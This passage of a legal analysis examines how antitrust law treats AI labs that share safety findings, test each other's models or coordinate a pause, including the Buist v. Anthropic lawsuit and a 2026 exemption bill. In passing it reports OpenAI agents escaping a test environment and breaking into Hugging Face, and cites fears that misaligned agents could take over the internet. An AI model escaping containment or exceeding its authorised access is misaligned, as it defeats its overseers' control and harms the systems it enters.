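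The attorneys general can sue on their own, so new federal guidelines would not fully protect a lab if they disagreed.

The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines by early December 2026. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One wanted companies that ask about a particular plan to get prompt answers.

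### Asking for clearance

Companies can already ask the federal antitrust agencies about a proposed arrangement. The Justice Department issues business review letters, which state whether it currently intends to challenge the arrangement, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. In October 2014 the department used this procedure to clear a platform on which companies planned to share reports of cyber threats. *Just Security* objects that an answer often takes months. A lab that has just learned that its rivals' models share a dangerous flaw cannot wait that long, and the models may be obsolete by the time the letter arrives. The letter also does not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

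The delay is partly within the agencies' control. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about joint work on public health during the Covid-19 pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Labs could also ask in advance for one letter covering all future exchanges of a particular type, such as warnings about biological capabilities with release dates removed. This would work less well for dangers nobody had foreseen.

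Labs could also rely on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. The Act's definition of a venture includes experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research results, so joint testing fits it well. If the companies notify the agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement, anyone who sues over the disclosed conduct can recover only their actual losses, not three times that amount.

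*Just Security* argues that notification will generally not be available to AI labs because a formal contract often does not suit fast-moving research. This is true when an engineer needs to call a counterpart the same afternoon, but two labs that test each other's models every few months could sign one contract to cover all the tests. The Act also guarantees review under the rule of reason even without notification. Its exclusions are a more serious limit. They include agreements to restrict output and exchanges of price or cost information that the research does not reasonably require.

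### The European rule

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. It applies to American labs that sell in Europe, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions: it improves products or promotes technical progress, consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is indispensable, and substantial competition remains.

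In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examine fourteen proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies under this article, including exchanges of information and common standards. They conclude that carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious concerns, though legal uncertainty alone could deter companies from cooperating. A lab can design the exchange so that it does not restrict competition, or rely on the exemption. Joint testing could plausibly meet the four conditions if the labs share only what the tests require and continue to compete on everything else. But the labs would have to assess this themselves and prove it if challenged.

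The EU still has a clear market-share threshold for joint research, which the United States no longer has. An EU regulation that took effect in July 2023 exempts many research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is 25% or less. The largest labs would probably exceed that threshold, as they would the old American one.

European law is stricter about private conversations. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice, and that courts will presume a company still active in the market used what it learned from its rivals. A lab that receives an email about a competitor's launch date therefore faces legal risk even if it never asked for the information or replied. It should object in writing and keep the email away from anyone who sets prices or plans releases. A private warning that contains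 only technical details of a danger avoids most of this risk.

In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, during technical talks, not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the rules required, although they had the technology to do it. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission accepted that the carmakers could lawfully discuss quality standards and develop some software together. Comparing methods of testing AI models for a dangerous capability is close to that lawful cooperation, but labs would repeat the carmakers' violation if they promised each other not to make their models any safer than the law demands.

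## May competing labs agree to slow down or pause?

Labs that share findings or test each other's models remain free to decide what to build and when to sell it. A coordinated pause takes away some of that freedom, because each lab promises its rivals that it will stop or delay work under stated conditions. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a pause may be both the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Courts had little reason to consider whether labs may agree to pause until September 2026, when the heads of four leading developers publicly supported slower progress and some of their customers sued them six days later.

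### Why a lab rarely stops alone

The case for a pause is that AI is improving faster than people are learning to control it. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months, or increases about eightfold in a year.

A lab that stops alone loses customers, and the danger from its competitors remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs each earn $10 billion a year and face a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each of them $100 billion. If one pauses, it loses $5 billion of business to the other, and the chance of disaster falls only to 8%. If both pause, neither loses business and the chance falls to 4%. Subtracting the expected cost of a disaster from each lab's earnings gives these results, in billions of dollars:

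| | Lab B continues | Lab B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A continues | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 7, B: −3 |
| Lab A pauses | A: −3, B: 7 | A: 6, B: 6 |

Each lab does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and end up with nothing, although they could have had 6 each. This result depends on how bad the labs expect a disaster to be. If it would cost each of them more than $250 billion, even pausing alone would be worthwhile. But a lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may still conclude that it should stay ahead of them.

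In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explain this differently, and both may be right. Felstead says no lab could be confident the others would follow, while Amodei says the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them during a pause.

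Individual labs sometimes pause training. Fortune reported on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents escaped from an isolated test environment. Such a pause can let a company fix a fault in its own system, but it doesn't slow the other labs.

### A pause triggered by a failed test

The most detailed proposal is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). As Felstead describes it, the scheme has five steps:

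1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models and publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop their own work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate the capability and put precautions in place.
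5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

A lab can test its own model and stop work on it without involving others. The antitrust problem begins when other labs have to stop too, because lab A's failed test then keeps lab B's product off the market, even if B has found nothing wrong with it. If the labs must also agree on when the thresholds have been met, they control each other's release dates.

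Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme, and the legal risk depends on what connects the labs.

The law does not forbid labs from each deciding independently to pause under public pressure, because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must do more than allege that competitors behaved alike.

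Labs still need to be careful about what they say to each other, even in public. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients, and asked them to make other cinemas charge higher prices. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that the distributors had discussed it, because each took part knowing the others had received the same invitation. The FTC can also challenge an invitation that nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a public investor call to propose terms for ending a price war. A lab that announces "we will pause if our competitors do" takes a similar risk.

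**Separate contracts with a common auditor.** Each lab hires the same outside auditor and promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another lab's model has failed, but the labs sign nothing with each other. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. But separate contracts do not always protect competitors from antitrust liability. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), toy makers had each agreed with the retailer to limit what they sold to discount warehouses, several on condition that their rivals did the same. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another.

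The law on a common auditor is therefore unclear. Each lab would take much less legal risk by promising to pause only when its own model fails, though the other labs would remain free to continue.

If the labs sign a contract to notify each other of failures and to pause, Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat it as a restriction on output and condemn it under the per se rule. Agreeing to slow down would carry nearly as much legal risk as agreeing to stop, since an agreement to release models every nine months instead of every six also limits what customers can buy. Restricting research as well as sales would not help the labs either. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

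The labs' best hope would be that courts hesitate to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, or in industries where rivals must cooperate for the product to exist. The Supreme Court applied the second exception to college football in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), because teams cannot play without common rules. Chatbots do not require such cooperation, and labs have sold them for years without it. A formal agreement to pause is probably illegal, although no court has ruled on one.

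### What makes a pause work also proves the agreement

The labs in the table would both gain from pausing together, but each would gain slightly more by secretly continuing while the other stopped, so a promise alone would not hold. If each lab had to pay a $2 billion penalty for continuing, its gain from cheating would fall from 7 to 5, less than the 6 it gets by keeping its word. Each lab would also need a way to check that the other had stopped, perhaps by inspecting its data centres.

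According to Felstead, the central difficulty is that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties that make a pause credible also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. In most conspiracy cases, plaintiffs have to piece an agreement together from phone records and suspicious price rises, but here they could attach the contract to the complaint. Price-fixing cartels need similar measures because their members are also tempted to cheat, so a judge who saw competitors inspecting and fining one another would recognise the resemblance to a cartel.

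In an essay that Felstead discusses, the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, set demanding requirements for a useful pause. Several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to decide in advance what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Each of these details makes the pause more likely to work but harder to defend in court.

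Verification carries less legal risk if it does not depend on what competitors do. A lab can invite outside evaluators to check that it keeps its own safety commitments and publish what they find. This is evidence only that the lab made promises to the public, not that it made an agreement with competitors.

### Can safety justify suppressing competition?

If the labs persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason, they could offer a justification, most obviously that the pause might prevent a catastrophe. But in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

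Applied to a pause, the Court's reasoning runs like this:

- Even under the rule of reason, a court may consider only how an agreement affects competition.
- Congress has already decided that competition serves the public, and that decision covers safety and quality as well as price.
- A pause makes people safer by reducing competition, because the labs develop and release less than they otherwise would.
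- Defending it on safety grounds therefore amounts to arguing that competition in AI is harmful.
- Only Congress can act on that argument, so a court must ignore it.

Some case law supports a broader view of what courts may consider. MIT and the Ivy League universities had agreed to offer the same financial aid to students admitted to more than one of them. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court told the trial judge to look more seriously at the claim that this helped poorer students attend. But in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that the social value of college sports justified relaxing antitrust law for them, and said that such requests should be made to Congress.

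Another reply, which Felstead suggests, is that a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. Competition encourages a seller to protect its customers, but someone killed by an engineered pathogen may never have been a customer of the lab whose model helped to make it. This is a weakness in the assumption that competition produces safe products, but it was also present in 1978, since a cheap bridge can collapse on people who had no say in hiring the engineer. The labs would have to persuade a court that the scale of the danger changes the rule, and the Court's reasoning contains no exception for very large dangers.

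The labs could instead deny that they are suppressing competition. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body for AI developers, comparable to the American Medical Association, could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. Courts might judge such a ban under the rule of reason if it corrected a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge a professional's work, and did not directly affect price or output. The paper calls this argument plausible but does not claim it would win. The argument fits a rule about how engineers should test a model much better than it fits a pause, which directly affects output.

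One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel of antitrust experts gave a good reason for keeping the 1978 rule. If courts could excuse a restraint because it makes people safer, companies would soon ask them to weigh other social and economic goals too. Coal producers, for example, could agree to cut output and defend the agreement as good for the climate. As the law stands, a safety defence of a formal pause would probably fail. Even a lab that expected to win might decide against a pause to avoid years of litigation.

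### From an essay to a lawsuit

By late June 2026, the Anthropic Institute had published an essay on AI systems that can design and build their own successors. The Institute said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. It expected that Anthropic would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warned that a pause by one developer alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

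*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes a complaint alleging that executives of the three companies signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which Amodei published on 12 September, cited that break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over much of the internet. He was also concerned that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic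 countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Amodei said "pacing" meant allowing enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

He acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He wrote that the government did not have to take part in the labs' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

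Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also expressed support that day. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI could start without an antitrust exemption or a new law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

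Four paying chatbot subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. Their only claim is that the four companies violated section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want three times their losses and an order ending the alleged agreement.

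### What the subscribers would have to prove

The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. Stan notes that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses and does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The lack of secret evidence does not defeat the claim, because an open agreement can be as illegal as a hidden one, and under *Interstate Circuit* an invitation followed by joint action may be enough.

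It is harder to tell what the companies agreed to do. None of the quoted replies mentions a model, a date or a rate of progress. "Dario is right" expresses an opinion, and people can share an opinion without promising each other anything. According to Levine's account of the complaint, Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, but that step only lets evaluators in. His remark about not waiting for an exemption referred to "the work of providing this confidence", which may also mean letting evaluators in. Amodei had put limits on progress in his second step and said that parts of it needed government support, which suggests that he did not think he already had a deal.

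The complaint cites his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood their conduct as coordination, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without an exemption as evidence of intent. Using the request this way seems unfair to a company that openly asks whether a plan is lawful, and if courts accepted it, company lawyers would advise executives to stop asking. OpenAI's decision is better evidence for the plaintiffs, but only if the company went ahead with a slowdown and not just with outside evaluation.

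The private contacts probably matter more than the public posts. If the court lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the working group's records. Notes about delaying particular releases would make their case much stronger, but notes about how to test for dangerous capabilities would help the companies. SpaceXAI seems to face the least legal risk. It was not included in the July statement or the joint work Lehane confirmed, so the main evidence against it is Musk's post.

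The plaintiffs must also show harm. They argue that subscribers pay for future improvements as well as today's model, so subscribers are overcharged if improvements slow down and the price stays the same. Suppose a $20 monthly subscription is worth 10% less than it would have been under full competition. The overcharge is $2 a month, or $240 million a year for 10 million subscribers, and the companies would owe three times that.

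The theory is sensible, but the 10% would be very hard to prove. An economist would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, in an industry where progress is irregular and companies hold models back for many reasons. The complaint also concedes that any effect has not yet appeared in products, because the alleged agreement dates from September and development takes months. It argues that the companies' incentives have already changed and that a court should stop the agreement before the harm occurs, which supports an injunction better than damages.

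By early October all four companies had received the complaint, and their responses were due on 14 and 15 October. The court does not appear to have made any substantive rulings since then. The first case conference is scheduled for 23 December, and nobody has yet shown in court that the companies agreed to anything.

### Who supports an exemption?

The companies have asked for more than Amodei's essay suggested. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for conversations would not protect a resulting agreement to slow down, so the broader exemption fits the plan better. It is also much easier to attack, and the administration has called the request "moat-digging", after the business term "moat" for a barrier that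 keeps competitors out.

On social media, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", the Associated Press reports. The White House has since been more receptive to outside checks. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Embedding evaluators would not require an exemption, since each company can admit them on its own.

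The FTC is considering new guidelines on collaborations among competitors. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, had opposed withdrawing the old ones. New guidelines would explain how the antitrust agencies interpret the Sherman Act, but they could not exempt anyone from it.

European enforcers have been no more enthusiastic. Law360 has reported the EU antitrust chief's view that competition in AI reduces risk, which is close to the opposite of Amodei's view. EU case law is strict about agreements to supply less. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), Irish beef processors agreed to cut capacity to save a struggling industry, and the Court of Justice held that the plan had the object of restricting competition. But European law has no exact equivalent of the per se rule, so labs could still seek an exemption under Article 101(3). They would have to prove that nothing less restrictive than a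 pause would be enough.

Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse", although they propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A leading company has an obvious interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead. That does not make the danger less real, but it is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the pace.

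The experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel mostly preferred guidance to a formal exemption. One warned of a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another argued that AI should be regulated in advance because developers had shown they could not be relied on to put safety first. A third was willing to consider an exemption as well as guidance, because explicit coordination without either would put competition on a "slippery slope".

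### Asking the government to require it

If Congress ordered developers to stop work on any model that crossed a specified threshold, each lab would be obeying the law rather than a promise to its competitors, so there would be no conspiracy to punish. Felstead calls a statutory pause the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. It would also solve the problem in the table, since a government fine could replace the private penalty and government inspectors could check that every lab had stopped.

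The statute would have to require the pause. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices said that federal officials had known about their programme and approved it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. A president's encouraging speech or an agency's letter would not protect labs from private plaintiffs either. A state could order a pause itself, because *Parker v. Brown* (1943) exempts a state's own regulation from the Sherman Act, but it could not exempt an agreement between companies just by permitting it. Congress would also need to specify what triggers the pause and what ends it, because otherwise the labs would again have to negotiate release dates with each other.

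Some proposals would give the government control over releases without any agreement between companies. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Congress has not passed it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government authority to block dangerous models, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. The rules would apply only to very large models from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Exempting small companies partly answers the charge that large companies want regulation to keep out competitors, because the burden would fall on the companies asking for the rules.

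In his November essay, Amodei also relies more on legislation. He calls for speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and describes Anthropic's steps in the meantime as voluntary and unilateral. He says that stopping or pausing development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Labs can ask for such laws with little antitrust risk. If each writes to Congress separately, there is no agreement between them. They may also campaign together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had jointly lobbied for laws that would hurt trucking companies, and the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint appeals to government, even selfish ones. The plaintiffs in *Buist* likewise do not object to the companies asking Congress, the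 White House or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Labs may not agree to stop work until they get the law they want. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The lawyers were free to lobby for the increase, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though better pay might well have improved their clients' defence.

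An American statute would not bind developers in China. If they continued while American labs stopped, the United States would be in the same position as a lab that pauses alone, and changing antitrust law would not help.

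## How could the law make room for safety measures without inviting abuse?

An act of Congress ordering a pause would protect the labs from antitrust suits, but Congress might take years to pass one. Companies and governments have other tools, and the quicker ones generally protect less. The tools also differ in who has to prove what and in how somebody could misuse them.

| Tool | Speed | Does it stop private and state suits? | Who has to prove what | Likely misuse |
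|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigning the measure | Days to months | Only if the new design breaks no law | The person suing must prove a violation | A company adopts a weaker measure and declares the problem solved |
| Agency guidance | Months or years to write, then immediate | Usually neither | Unchanged | Industry lobbies for loose wording |
| Case-by-case clearance | Usually months | Neither | The company must persuade the agency beforehand | The company describes its plan selectively |
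| Safe harbour | Years to enact, then immediate | Both, if the statute covers them | The company shows that it met listed conditions | A company meets the conditions and ignores their purpose |
| Affirmative defence | Years to enact, then protection at the end of a lawsuit | Both, if the company wins | The company must prove the defence | A cartel pleads safety |
| Authorised body | A year or more to set up, then fast | Depends on the statute | The applicant must qualify before it starts | The body leaks material or favours the industry |
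| Statutory duty | Years | Usually, for conduct the statute requires | The regulator must prove a breach | Large companies shape the duty to burden small ones |

The obvious first step is to redesign the measure, because that needs nobody's permission. An employer can drop a feature that predicts poorly, and a shop can tell customers that an outside company will scan their chats. Redesign doesn't help when every workable form of the measure is illegal, so Britain is setting up authorised testers for abuse images.

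Guidance normally leaves private plaintiffs free to sue, but Congress can make reliance on it a defence. Under section 713(b) of Title VII, an employer has a defence if it relied in good faith on a written opinion of the EEOC, even if the EEOC later withdraws the opinion or a court finds it wrong. An employer that updates its hiring model every month could ask for such an opinion on its method of correcting the model. The present EEOC would probably refuse, and the defence does not cover state-law claims. But Congress could create a similar defence against private suits for companies that rely in good faith on AI safety guidance.

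States can act without Congress. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that a state may let AI companies coordinate on safety despite federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court set two conditions for this in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). The state must clearly adopt a policy of replacing competition, and it must actively supervise what the companies do. A state official would have to review each delay the companies agreed to, but few states employ people who can judge whether a model is dangerous. Supervision can also fail to protect consumers. North Carolina let two hospitals in Asheville combine under state supervision in the 1990s, and economists later found that prices there rose much faster than at comparable hospitals.

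### The cybersecurity law of 2015

Companies that found malicious software on their networks once hesitated to warn their competitors. In 2000, the Justice Department told an electric-power research group that it would not challenge exchanges of this kind. Fourteen years later, according to Just Security, the department and the FTC found that lawyers were still advising companies against sharing. The agencies responded with a policy statement in April 2014, but companies remained uncertain because the statement could not bind private plaintiffs or displace state law. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015.

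The Act lets companies share technical signs of an attack, and ways to defend against it, with each other and with the government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That phrase overrides privacy statutes as well as antitrust law. But a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that followed the rules. Price-fixing remains illegal. *Just Security* says the Act may not have changed much about what antitrust law permitted, but made the law far clearer. After the Act passed, company lawyers could approve an exchange by checking it against a list.

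The evidence on whether the Act increased sharing is mixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others, according to Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it's too late*. But in 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Legal protection evidently did not keep companies and agencies using a system they found unhelpful.

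Congress has since unintentionally tested what happens without the Act by letting it expire twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share.

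This could mean that the protection matters less than its supporters say, or that companies with ten years' practice and good reason to expect a renewal kept sharing through a short gap. The second explanation fits Daniel's remark about newcomers better. If it is right, AI labs would benefit from a statute more than cybersecurity firms do now, because the labs have no settled habit of sharing. Thirty-five business groups still consider the Act essential and asked Congress on 1 November to renew it for ten years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

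The Act will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, explains that legislators gave the Act an expiry date to prompt debate about it. But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has used the date as leverage in a different argument. He will not support a long renewal without a provision to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. An expiry date is a sensible precaution against abuse, but this one has made the law hard to rely on. Congress could instead keep the protection in force until it votes to remove it, and require an independent review every few years.

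Commentators disagree about how far the 2015 Act already covers AI. *Just Security* says the Act does not cover the current risks. Daniel thinks he could make "a good argument" that the Act's definitions cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like Congress to add distillation attacks. According to *Bureaucracy Times*, experts told the GAO that uncertainty over liability is a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

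No court appears to have found that companies used the 2015 Act as cover for a cartel. That is encouraging, but a warning about an unreleased AI model can reveal a good deal about what its owner plans to sell, whereas a malicious network address has almost no commercial value to a competitor.

### Pre-approved changes to medical AI

The cybersecurity law protects exchanges between companies. Makers of medical devices had a different problem, because they could need government approval to repair their own products.

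Suppose an app that examines photographs for skin cancer detects 90% of melanomas on light skin but only 70% on dark skin. Its maker retrains the model until it detects 90% on both. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the review can take months. If the app examines 100 melanomas on dark skin each month, the old version misses 30 and the new one would miss 10. Over a five-month review, the old version would miss 100 more melanomas than the new one.

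In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve future changes together with the device. The FDA calls the document a predetermined change control plan, and its guidance of December 2024 on AI devices divides the plan into three parts:

1. A description of each change the maker intends to make, such as retraining the model on more photographs of dark skin.
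2. A protocol for making the change. It sets out which data the maker will use, how it will test the new version, and what results the new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

For the skin app, the protocol might require at least 85% detection on dark skin, a drop of no more than one percentage point on light skin, and no more than 10% false alarms. Under the plan, the maker can release the new version without another application only if it meets all three requirements. The maker also cannot use the plan to turn the app into a test for another disease, because the device has to keep its approved purpose.

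The FDA still has to review the plan, so the first approval is no faster, but later repairs can take days. The maker bears the burden of proof before the change rather than in a lawsuit afterwards. Patients keep most of their rights. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient bring state-law claims over a device that had gone through the FDA's lighter review, as most AI devices do. Makers of devices that have passed the full approval process have much stronger protection from such claims under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

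A maker could abuse the arrangement by proposing tests it knows it can pass, perhaps on photographs taken in better light than patients have at home. It also checks its own updates, so the FDA may learn of a bad one only after patients have used it. The agency can manage both dangers if it has the staff to question the protocol and inspect the maker's records.

The same method would suit the hiring model that changes every month. The developer could set out in January how it will measure pass rates, which features it may remove, and how much accuracy it will give up. Each later correction would then follow a rule the developer wrote before the affected applicants applied, which is the timing favoured in *Ricci*. No agency currently approves such plans for hiring models, although an EEOC opinion under section 713(b) could come close. Such a plan would not make separate pass marks for men and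 women lawful, because an agency cannot approve what section 703(l) prohibits.

### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law. Two House members introduced it there. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* creates an antitrust exemption for work on six risks:

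- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, develops or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps somebody to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it, contain it or shut it down.
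- AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above.
- Unauthorised access to an AI system creates a substantial risk of one of those harms, or benefits one of the four countries.

The list includes the dangers that most worry the largest labs but omits several that harm people now. The bill would not protect a lab that warned its rivals about a prompt for generating child abuse images, or labs that compared methods for detecting suicidal users. Both exchanges are probably lawful already, but so were most of those the 2015 Act protected.

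Under the bill, companies could share information or assistance about a covered risk in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing it. They could also agree to delay or limit AI development or release for that purpose, after sending written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. The bill does allow other purposes to account for an "insubstantial part" of the action, though it doesn't define "insubstantial". A company that receives information must have internal controls that limit the use of that information for anything else.

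The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove good faith and exclusive purpose. The 2015 Act is more favourable to defendants because it requires courts to dismiss suits promptly. Placing this burden on the companies makes sense here because a delay can cost customers money. But a lab would still have to hand over its records and possibly wait years for a verdict, which is what its lawyers fear most about antitrust cases.

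The bill borrows its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 Act, so it also covers state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal ones. It does not override privacy law. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. The bill would let providers compare such accounts without risking antitrust liability, but the Stored Communications Act might still stop them from comparing the prompts.

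An earlier draft gave the government more control. Bob Latta, the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) for the defence bill in June. It required notice to the FTC as well, and removed the exemption whenever either agency determined that companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Labs could hardly have relied on protection that an official could end by changing their mind, whereas under the July text the government has to persuade a judge.

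The bill has not become law. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists its introduction in the Senate and no later action, and it does not appear to have moved since. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence bill. Congress was still working on that bill in early December. Any bill it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will have to start again.

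### How the bill would treat a 60-day delay

Suppose labs A and B each plan to release a new model next week. A's testers find that its model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen, and B runs the same test and gets the same result. The labs agree to hold back both models for 60 days while they build and test a filter.

Biological weapons are on the list, and the test results are good evidence that the models could substantially help someone make one. Before the delay begins, the labs must notify the Justice Department of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They can start the delay the same day because the bill has no waiting period, whereas companies planning a large merger must usually wait 30 days after notifying the government.

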